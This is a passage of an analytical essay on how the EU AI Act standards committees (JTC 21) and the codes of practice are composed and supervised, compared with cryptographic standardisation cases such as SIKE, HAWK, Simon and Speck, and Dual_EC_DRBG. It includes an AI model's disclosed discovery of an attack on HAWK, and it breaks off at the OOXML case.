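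Both points seem to favour the public, and the Office published a report of the meeting in August. But the Taskforce includes only officials and companies, so most of the thousand original participants have no seat while those two groups interpret the text. A trade union that wants the monitoring to cover hiring software has to persuade the Office from outside. It can at least use a new complaint tool. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions this tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel may be the most useful of the three, because its members can question a company's technical claims without needing the company's goodwill.

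### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission used a similar method for a second code, on marking AI-generated content. The Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic images, audio, video and text, and people who publish deepfakes to label them. Independent experts again drafted the code, with input from a wide range of groups, including WITNESS. Signing is again voluntary. The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though the marking requirement applies in full only from December.

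More than 180 organisations were on the second code's first list of signatories, compared with 21 for the whole of the general-purpose code. Far more organisations publish AI-generated content than train large models, and labelling a video costs much less than evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, so the larger number does not make the second code proportionately more legitimate. With more signatories, each signature matters less, so a single company has less leverage when it threatens not to sign.

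Outsiders can also check this code's results more easily. A journalist can download a synthetic image, compress it, post it on a social network and see whether the mark survives. If it does not, she has evidence that the AI Office can use, whatever she thinks of how the experts wrote the code. Outsiders have no similar test for whether a developer searched hard enough for an evaluator or was right to leave discrimination off its list of risks.

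## Who takes part and what outsiders can see

A journalist can test a mark on a synthetic image without knowing who wrote the code of practice behind it, but she can't test an acceptable level of risk that way. She may therefore want to know who sat on the committee that chose the level and what they said. These questions concern the committee's balance, meaning which interests are present and how much weight each has, and its openness, meaning what outsiders can read about its work.

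A committee can be balanced without being transparent, or the reverse. Suppose a committee divides its seats equally among AI companies, employers, trade unions and equality bodies, but meets in private and publishes only the finished standard. It is balanced, but an outsider such as a rejected job applicant has no way of knowing that. NIST is closer to the reverse. It usually posts the comments it receives, but nothing ensures that trade unions submit as many as software companies do.

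Outsiders cannot check whether a committee is balanced if its membership is secret. In JTC 21, two counts made a few months apart produced opposite majorities.

### Two counts of the same committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported finding 143 people who took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) were outside these groups.

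The campaigners built their list mainly by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from speaker profiles. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the campaigners could not confirm every name. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the list missed at least a quarter of them.

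Consultants have good reason to mention a seat on an important committee online, because it helps them sell their expertise, while civil servants gain little by doing so. This would inflate Corporate Europe Observatory's figure for the business share, though nobody can say by how much. The organisation saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee.

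The second count came from the committee's own inclusiveness group, which ETUC leads. On 14 March 2025 the group launched a questionnaire about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, which requires a login. The Commission's summary gives neither the number of replies nor a separate share for each group.

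Both counts could be correct. People choose whether to answer a questionnaire, and those who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer one about it. Suppose a committee has 110 experts from business and 90 others. If 40% of the business experts and 60% of the others reply, the results will cover 44 people from business and 54 others. The others would then make up 55% of respondents, although they are only 45% of the committee.

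The treatment of consultants could have the same effect. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant who fills in a form may well tick "independent". In the group's own sample, 65 of the 143 people were from neither companies nor consultancies. If only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the non-business side would grow to 72, a bare majority. (This assumes that the 29 unclassified people all belong on that side, which is generous.)

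The two counts are consistent on civil society, since a majority that includes professors, ministry officials and independents can still leave civil society with a 9% share. The 9% figure matters more to the job applicant, because a professor of computer science may be fair-minded about hiring software but was not appointed to represent the people it rejects.

The European Commission has used both descriptions of who takes part. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it said it held no official statistics and cited the questionnaire. It has also said that civil society experts are clearly more numerous in this work than in work on other product safety laws, which is believable, but few of them take part in that other work.

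Business probably supplies about half of the experts, and civil society perhaps a tenth. Neither count is reliable enough for a more exact figure.

### Companies in the national committees

JTC 21's experts draft the standards, but national bodies vote on them, so the membership of the national mirror committees matters at least as much as that of JTC 21. Only a few countries publish their committee's membership, and Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three of them.

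| National AI committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK (BSI), 89 members | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 members | No figure given | Fewer organisations than there are branches of Philips |

These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles because the national bodies published them, but they include many people who do very little. An officer of one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything. If the active members come mostly from companies that pay them to be there, as insiders said, the real imbalance is larger than the table shows. A very active campaigner could also have more influence than her single seat indicates.

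A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, if it pays the fees. It can then have employees in several delegations and in JTC 21's working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in its sample. Together, these three companies had nearly as many people in the committee as all of civil society, while most European companies had only one.

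Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands to voice similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". The anonymous account is one person's story, but Dornier's named account makes it easier to believe.

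This is a problem for consensus as well as for balance. The official definition of consensus depends on interests, and seven colleagues with one employer arguably represent only one. But according to the campaigners, speakers in a JTC 21 meeting are introduced only by name and country. A convenor who does not already know where the seven work may therefore mistake their similar comments for broad agreement across Europe.

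Companies also hold some of the more visible positions. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position, but one JTC 21 expert said the real influence lies "in how you say things", since a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly or abstain in a way that encourages others to object.

Critics also complained that JTC 21 held a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024 and that Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body picks the venue, and that a university had hosted the plenary after Dublin. Providing a meeting room probably gives a company less influence than having four employees with time to write the standards.

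### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the worldwide standard on AI management systems, is the best-documented test of whether company seats on committees affect the text of standards. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had little left to do. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also editing the corresponding European project.

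Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the law. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, explained that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. A separate argument concerned the meaning of "risk", which ISO and IEC's committee, SC 42, understood as risk to the organisation, including missed opportunities and lost profit. Under that definition, a maker of hiring software could weigh the harm of rejecting qualified women against the money it would lose by delaying the launch. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it for use under a law.

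The committee eventually agreed to go through the worldwide standard line by line, following it where it fitted the Act and departing from it elsewhere. The dispute had delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected companies of welcoming the delay because they preferred to keep AI standards at the worldwide level, but offered no proof.

The companies therefore lost the main argument, despite their numbers. They probably lost more because of the law than because of the balance of the committee, since the Commission had concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable and would later have to assess whatever the committee produced. Officials would have had less influence over a choice that the Act leaves open, such as which fairness measure to use.

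The worldwide committee, SC 42, is probably less balanced than the European one, although the evidence is thin. The most recent figures the campaigners could find for ISO were from 2004, long before SC 42 existed. Industry and consultants then made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%. People who attended both committees said that large technology companies were almost the only participants in SC 42.

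### Time, access and EU grants

The rules allow civil society to take part in JTC 21, but doing so takes a lot of time, and academics and campaigners who work without a team often find the process frustrating. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that preparing ETUC's feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job.

Newcomers also lose time waiting for access to the documents. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months. The working group on EN 18286 agreed on its draft about a year after the project began, so someone who waited nine months would have missed about three-quarters of the drafting. They would then have been arguing with people who had worked on standards for twenty years. Most experts also pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees.

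The EU tries to reduce the imbalance with money. According to the European Commission, its average yearly support for the Annex III organisations is:

- SBS, for small firms: €1.65 million
- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for the environment: €833,000
- ETUC, for workers: €366,000

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind. ETUC receives roughly a quarter of what ANEC does, and has to follow machinery as well as AI. The amounts reflect all of each organisation's work, so they are a poor guide to who most needs help with AI. Still, ETUC, which represents workers, has the smallest grant even though the law treats AI in recruitment and employment as high-risk.

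The Commission concluded in a June 2025 evaluation that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs. It also listed the length of the procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills among their main difficulties. Both findings can be true, because a grant may cover nearly all of an organisation's current work and still leave it unable to follow a second working group.

In 2012, when standards dealt mainly with product safety, EU law also set which interests would receive this funding. It included no organisation for people who face discrimination. The job applicant is not a customer of the company that makes the software, and she may not belong to a union. Equinet could speak for her, but it is not one of the four funded organisations. The Commission has other funds, such as StandICT.eu, which pays individual experts, and project grants that bring in people from academia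 and civil society. These help, though a project grant can run out before a standard is finished.

The few civil society experts in the working groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were helping to protect fundamental rights. Dornier was more cautious, because the countries had not yet voted.

### What the confidentiality rules cover

JTC 21 publishes more than most standards committees. It has a website and a LinkedIn group, and in autumn 2024 Hallensleben released a dashboard of several dozen work items, showing how closely many of them resembled ISO and IEC texts. He called this "highly unusual" for a committee and said public interest in AI justified it.

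Participants can see much more, including members' contact details and the minutes of each meeting, which list those present. But the platform does not list members' employers, so even participants have to find those out themselves. Participants may not pass working documents to outsiders.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, quotes the code of conduct as a promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", and one of its sources thought the rules were so broad that they ruled out any discussion of who was on the committee. The quotation leaves out the exceptions, which cover disclosure with consent and information in the official minutes. The rule also does not stop participants from announcing their own roles, and the group found 143 names through such announcements. But participants who are unsure what the rule permits will probably say nothing,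 particularly if they need the committee's goodwill.

Copyright is only a partial obstacle to disclosure. Experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, but an original owner may keep using its own contribution as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the joint work. ETUC could therefore probably publish a clause it had proposed, though not the draft it was meant for. This would show readers what ETUC wanted, but they still would not know who opposed it.

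The European Commission points out that anyone interested can register with a national body and ask to take part, and so gain access to the minutes. This fairly answers the charge of complete secrecy, but it does not help the public much, because anyone who joins must follow the same rules. A journalist, for example, could read the minutes but could not pass them on to her readers.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

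In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

The reply relies on a fine distinction between having access to documents and holding them. The European Commission says five officials in its AI Office can log in to the platform where the committee stores its documents, so they can read minutes that the Commission does not consider itself to hold. The campaigners could have asked for a formal review of the refusal but did not, so nobody tested whether the distinction was right.

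They had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. They wanted the Commission to bring in rules like those for its own expert groups, the panels that advise it on policy. Minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations would become public. Consultants would have to declare their interests and name the clients they represented, and the Commission would do more to balance the interests in the committee.

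European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the committee's members and their affiliations. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho thought this difficult to reconcile with recent judgments, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

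The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It objected that the quotation was incomplete, because the same answer had mentioned the Commission's power to endorse or reject finished standards. But it now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, though it maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. The campaigners would probably not have got this considerable change of emphasis without the inquiry.

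The Commission did not change its position on publication. It described CEN and CENELEC as private bodies whose organisation and procedures are internal matters. A year earlier it had cited personal data and copyright as its reasons, but in its new reply it relied mainly on the two bodies' commercial interests.

In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman accepted that the reply had explained how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include different groups, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness during drafting, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

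Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, the term for improper conduct by an EU institution, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

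The decision supports the argument that these standards get their authority from the Commission's supervision. Anjinho had seen internal documents that critics had not, and she judged the review meaningful. But she assessed only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. A finding that officials supervised them properly does not show that the committee was balanced.

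Her suggestions are not binding, so their effect depends on what the Commission is prepared to do. EU law already entitles it to demand any draft from the standards bodies, and its request for AI standards requires them to report every six months on how they involve different groups. CEN and CENELEC also receive EU funding. The Commission could make publishing participation figures a condition of its next request or grant. The two bodies could refuse, but they would risk losing work that brings them a good deal of influence.

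### Whether to publish affiliations and minutes

Affiliations are easier to disclose. A committee can publish its members' employers without naming the members. It could also publish totals, such as how many experts in each working group come from AI companies, consultancies or unions. Totals would have settled most of the argument over the two counts without identifying anyone. The privacy objection has some force against publishing a full list of members, since the list contains personal data, and an expert on bias testing might not want strangers to contact her about every unpopular clause.

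The European Commission has a stronger objection to copying the rules for its expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied this rule, it would exclude employees of companies that make AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason not to exclude people with an interest, but the committee could still require them to disclose it. An engineer from a hiring software company could stay on the committee as long as her employer was made public.

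Minutes are harder to publish. Experts in JTC 21 serve in a personal capacity, and one who works for a large company may concede a point that her employer would have fought. If the minutes named her, she might keep quiet, and the group could fail to reach a compromise. The IETF publishes its minutes and mailing lists, and its participants still change their minds in public. But the IETF gives its standards away, while CEN and CENELEC sell theirs, and the Commission says the effect of disclosure on their business would have to be assessed first.

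The commercial argument for confidentiality is much stronger for drafts than for minutes. A company might use a leaked late draft instead of buying the standard, but the minutes would be of little use for building a quality management system. Once the public enquiry had ended, a committee could publish its arguments and decisions without names. This would protect an engineer who made a concession and still let outsiders see why the group had rejected a stricter test.

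The case for secrecy has also weakened over time. No AI standard had legal effect when the Commission replied in February 2026, but EN 18286 now does. The Commission's legal argument about preparatory papers may still hold. But people affected by the standard now have a better reason to ask why the committee chose its wording, and disclosure can no longer harm the negotiations over that edition.

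Consultants need a separate rule that covers their clients. Corporate Europe Observatory heard from insiders that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. The campaigners demand only that consultants name the clients they represent in the committee. Consultants could therefore keep the rest of their client lists confidential, as they may reasonably want to. A consultant paid by a maker of hiring software to work on bias testing would have to name that company, but not a bank he advises on another matter. A false declaration would be hard to detect, but if one was discovered, the committee would have a clear reason to remove him.

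## When review stops a weak proposal

Publishing minutes and affiliations would let outsiders check a committee's work, but the job applicant gains only if the checking keeps bad clauses out of the standard. Supporters of open review say it does, because a flaw is unlikely to survive if enough people look for it. Someone has to notice the flaw, and the people in charge of the text then have to act on it.

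### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

In a hypothetical example, ten people review a draft standard for hiring software, and the draft's bias test overlooks age. Each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing the gap, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 89%.

Ten engineers who trained in the same field and work for similar companies are less useful, because they tend to overlook the same things. If that makes them equivalent to only two independent reviewers, the chance that anyone notices a flaw drops to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

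Suppose the committee changes its text in only three out of ten cases where someone has noticed a flaw. The chance of a correction is then 27% with ten independent reviewers, down from 89%, and 11% with the like-minded engineers.

Adding reviewers hardly helps a committee like this. Twenty independent reviewers would notice the gap 99% of the time, but the committee would still correct it only 30% of the time. If it kept the original ten reviewers but acted on six of every ten flaws they noticed, it would correct the gap 54% of the time. The enquiry on EN 18286 brought in 1,288 comments, so JTC 21 may well gain more from handling objections better than from collecting more of them.

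A committee should not accept every objection, since reviewers sometimes report flaws that do not exist. It needs a way to tell real flaws from imagined ones, which is much easier in some fields than in others.

### SIKE, HAWK and NIST's cryptography contests

Cryptography offers the best evidence, because an attacker can often prove that a design is weak. In December 2016 NIST opened a contest for encryption and signature methods that would withstand quantum computers, and it published 69 complete submissions the following year. Outsiders have no vote in these contests, but anyone can study the designs and comment, and NIST promises in *Round 3 Additional Signatures* to post all relevant comments in full. NIST also asks people to attack the entries. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged cryptographers to try to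 break the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of the original 69 submissions had been broken. He counted a submission as broken if a known attack on its smallest version took less work than guessing a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher. By December 2023, researchers had broken 33. They broke 21 during the first round, which lasted about thirteen months, and the other 12 in the nearly five years that followed. The first round therefore exposed 64% of the known failures. The true share may be lower, because undiscovered flaws can't be counted.

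NIST's judgement was a poor guide to which designs would last. Of the 48 submissions that survived the first round unbroken, NIST kept 28 and dropped 20. Researchers later broke 10 of the 28 but only 2 of the 20. Bernstein, who had entries in the contest, suggests that NIST may have valued speed over security, or that researchers may have paid more attention to the designs it kept. The figures don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that NIST needed outsiders to attack the designs.

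SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, had been in NIST's contest for more than four years when the attack on it appeared. NIST had kept it in for a fourth round in July 2022. On 30 July, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), an anonymous post on NIST's public forum, drew attention to a paper by the cryptographers Castryck and Decru. Their code broke the version of SIKE with the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

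Fourteen minutes after the post, David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, replied that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". He mentioned a possible repair, but within two weeks another paper claimed to break the repaired version too. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the designers advised against using SIKE and that NIST eliminated it.

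HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its security depended on hiding the structure of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in its lattice could halve HAWK's security, measured in bits. They did not know of such a symmetry and concluded that HAWK was unaffected. NIST (2026) advanced it to the third round in May 2026 as one of nine candidates. But NIST also thought that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed a more complete understanding, as quoted in Mattsson (2026), *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*.

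An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found the missing symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model and one researcher developed the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped to manage the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work, which suggests that even reviewers with identical training do not always miss the same things.

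Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so people could find the flaw too, although looking for an attack is easier once you know that one exists.

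The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for attackers, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is still far beyond any computer, but it is well below the minimum NIST set in its first contest. The minimum was the work needed to guess an AES-128 key, which NIST put at about 2¹⁴³. The designers could have doubled the size of the scheme, but it would then have been too inefficient to compete.

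The numerical threshold predated the attack, so nobody had to argue about whether 2¹⁰⁸ steps was safe enough. In both cases, action was almost certain once someone had noticed the flaw. The designers conceded before NIST had to rule, since denying a result that others could check would only have damaged their reputations.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

Reviewers can also stop a proposal that nobody has broken. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. In 2014 the American standards body proposed them to the ISO and IEC working group on cryptography. NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers became the project's editors. Delegates had reason to be cautious, because the NSA had earlier promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator widely suspected of containing a back door.

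A cipher of this kind scrambles data in repeated rounds, and too few rounds leave it open to attack. Delegates asked how the NSA had chosen the number. The agency eventually published an explanation in 2017, which put the safety margin (the share of rounds beyond the reach of known attacks) at about 30% on average and never below 25%. Delegates combined the document's own figures and got lower margins for most versions, and no more than about 18% for any version of Speck. The NSA's editors replied that the delegates had misread the document. They later revised one of its estimates, and they refused to say whether the agency knew of attacks that outsiders had not found.

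The national bodies voted three times on whether to move the draft forward, which took a two-thirds majority.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Late 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The second ballot cleared the threshold, but the working group still found sustained opposition on a substantial issue and held another ballot. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the sixteen countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group's parent committee confirmed the cancellation.

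Tech Monitor attributes the refusal to fears of a back door and to claims that the NSA would not answer questions about the design. The NSA says it knows of no way to exploit either cipher. The working group did not contradict this, and said its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. Most of the detail about the meetings comes from delegates who opposed the ciphers, so the NSA's conduct may look worse than it was. But the votes and the gaps in the NSA's explanation do not depend on what those delegates thought of the editors.

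Simon and Speck may therefore have been good ciphers that were badly justified in the proposal. The working group was still right to refuse them, because a cipher's users cannot judge its security and have to rely on others to check it. The academics who published attacks on shortened versions of the ciphers had no vote, but their work gave the national delegates something to compare the NSA's claims with.

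The refusal did not keep the ciphers out of other ISO standards. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced that in November 2018, seven months after Wuhan, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse. These standards came from a different committee, on automatic identification and data capture, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one on Simon in April 2024. The NSA argues that radio tags have so little power and circuitry that they need ciphers like these, which is a fair point. But a supplier whose proposal fails in one committee can succeed in another, and a customer who sees an ISO number on the product is unlikely to know about the refusal.

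### The Commission's review of the AI Act drafts

The Commission reviewed the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act in private. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials, mostly from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, read and commented on every draft. They used the checklist they will apply to the finished standards, so the drafters learned early what could lead to a refusal.

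One criterion on the list is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This criterion suits a test of accuracy much better than it suits a standard on risk or quality management, which largely covers how a company works.

The European Commission says its objections, mainly to the drafts' detail, scope and structure, showed JTC 21's experts which gaps remained and what it expected. But it has not published its comments, so outsiders cannot check how many led to changes or which flaws the officials missed.

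Officials also compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, and found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the system. Rewording a few clauses would not have removed these differences, so the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. Experts in JTC 21 who had raised the same mismatch could then cite the ruling, which their opponents could not overturn by a vote.

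Comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 was less conclusive than running an attack, since lawyers can disagree about what a law means. It was enough because the officials who made the comparison also had the power to refuse the standard. As with Simon and Speck, the refusal covered only one use. Companies can still follow ISO/IEC 42001 and advertise that they do, but this does not give them a presumption of conformity under the Act.

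### Which AI safety standards have the same protection

Four conditions helped reviewers in these cases: they could read the text, they had a test that could settle the dispute, they did not all share the proposer's interests, and someone could reject the proposal. AI safety standards meet these conditions only partly.

Outsiders can read a draft European standard, though sometimes only for a fee, and have twelve weeks to comment. Cryptographers had thirteen months for the first round of NIST's contest, with free access to the designs, and still missed at least a third of the broken designs. A longer comment period would help most with standards on unfamiliar subjects, but companies are already waiting for those standards.

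JTC 21's reviewers have different interests, though few of them represent civil society. They have less incentive to find flaws than cryptographers, who can make their careers by breaking a famous design. An expert who exposes a weak clause on human oversight gets little credit outside the committee, and her employer may have preferred the weak clause.

The availability of a decisive test varies most from one standard to another.

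| Subject of the standard | What a critic could demonstrate | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | An investigator cannot reconstruct a decision from a log that complies | Which records are worth their cost |
| Cybersecurity | An attack succeeds against a system that meets every requirement | How much protection is enough |
| Bias | A system passes the prescribed test but treats groups unequally by another measure | Which measure of fairness should count |
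| Risk management | A provider follows every step and still accepts a serious risk | Which risks are acceptable |

Nobody can break a risk management clause the way Castryck and Decru broke SIKE. Suppose a clause told providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level and record the reasons. A critic could point out that a company would comply even if its triage software missed 50 of 500 seriously ill patients, provided it recorded that hospital staff would probably catch them. The committee could answer that any competent assessor would object, or that the clause is flexible on purpose because hospitals differ. Both answers are reasonable, and the critic has no experiment that would refute them.

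The committee could test the clause by giving the same case to ten assessors and asking each whether the company complies. If six said yes and four said no, the clause would clearly leave room for arbitrary choices, which is grounds for rejection under the Commission's checklist. The trial would not show whether the accepted level of risk was right, since all ten assessors might agree on one that was far too high. But it would give both sides a result to examine instead of a dispute about wording.

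AI reviewers could make some of this easier. A model that can find a hidden symmetry in a lattice can probably also search a draft for loopholes and describe hypothetical companies that exploit them. But people would still have to decide which loopholes matter. Anthropic had the same problem with another of the model's results, a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. That attack needs too much data for anyone to run it in full, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it could be run in full.

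When no decisive test exists, a committee can put the burden of proof on the people who propose the text, as the ISO working group did with Simon and Speck. NIST did something similar when it chose between two encryption methods, HQC and BIKE. Both occasionally fail to decrypt a message, and too many failures would help an attacker. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST chose HQC because researchers understood its failure rate better, although recent work suggested that BIKE could reach a safe rate with minor changes. For a risk management standard, the national bodies could refuse to approve a clause until its drafters had explained why following it would leave a company with an acceptable risk.

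This approach gives obstructive members an excuse to keep asking questions. It also works best when little is lost by refusing a proposal. NIST had eight other signature schemes left after HAWK's withdrawal, and the ISO standard that would have included Simon and Speck already contained two other ciphers. JTC 21, by contrast, has only one draft on risk management, and the duties it supports begin in December 2027. The Commission has told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, and that it would reconsider writing its own common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. If it prepared such a text in advance, its officials could refuse a weak risk management standard and companies would still have something to follow.

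## When review lets a weak standard through

A weak standard can survive review for several reasons, each with its own remedy. The people in charge may hear about a flaw and leave it in. Supporters may win a vote before anyone has had time to study the final text. A committee may agree on wording too vague to restrain anyone, or finish its work after the technology has changed. Companies and governments may settle the matter outside the committee. The question in each case is whether giving outsiders a vote would have helped, or whether another change would have helped more.

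### Dual_EC_DRBG and the ignored warnings

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating these numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed.

Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. In each round, the generator multiplies both points by a secret number s. The point sQ gives the output, which others may see, and sP gives the secret for the next round. If P and Q are unrelated, seeing sQ doesn't help anyone find sP.

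But whoever chooses the constants can pick a number d and set P = dQ. Multiplying the output by d then gives d × sQ = sP, which reveals the next secret and therefore all the later output. The generator discards a few bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try every possibility for them. Nobody else can find d from P and Q, so the back door is invisible. The NSA supplied the values of P and Q that the standard recommended.

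Researchers pointed this out in 2005, before NIST published anything. The design was also under review at X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry, where NIST took part in the discussions. In 2006 other researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified the generator. Discarding more bits would have removed the bias and, as it turned out, closed the back door too. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

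NIST responded to the warning about P and Q by adding a method for generating other constants, but it still recommended the NSA's and required them in any product that sought its validation. When the security expert Bruce Schneier raised the problem in *Wired* in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules eventually included the generator.

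In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it removed the algorithm from its guidance. It also asked a panel of outside experts to review its process. The experts' assessments appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

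Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, but also that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. He traced the error to several causes. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so it deferred to the NSA. Some companies had already started using the X9 version, which made changes harder. Committees like X9 also tend to accept a proposal if one member is determined to pass it and the rest think it harmless. NIST then adopted too much of X9's version without judging it independently.

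A NIST staff member told the panel that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Vint Cerf, a panel member and one of the internet's designers, thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves, but he agreed that the agency needed enough expertise of its own to judge an algorithm without depending on the NSA.

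Giving the researchers a vote would probably have changed little. Nobody voted on NIST's version, and X9's members approved the generator even after discussing the possible back door. Requiring NIST only to reply would not have been enough either, since it did reply to Schneier. Requiring it to address the substance of the criticism would have helped much more. NIST could have required the NSA to show how it had chosen P and Q, or replaced them with constants generated at random in public. Felten thought NIST could easily have done this, and it would have removed both the risk and the suspicion.

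AI committees could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a draft bias test lets the maker of hiring software choose its own test data. A critic objects that a company could pick data that makes its product look fair, and the committee answers that no company is known to do this. The committee should instead ask why the standard allows it.

### OOXML and its two ballots

Office Open XML, or OOXML, is Microsoft's format for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Governments increasingly wanted to buy software that used standard formats, and ISO had already published one, OpenDocument, in 2006. Microsoft took its format to Ecma International, an industry standards body that had a category A liaison with the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. Ecma had no vote on the committee, but in December 2006 it submitted the finished text under a "fast-track" procedure, which allowed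 one month for an initial review and five months for a ballot.

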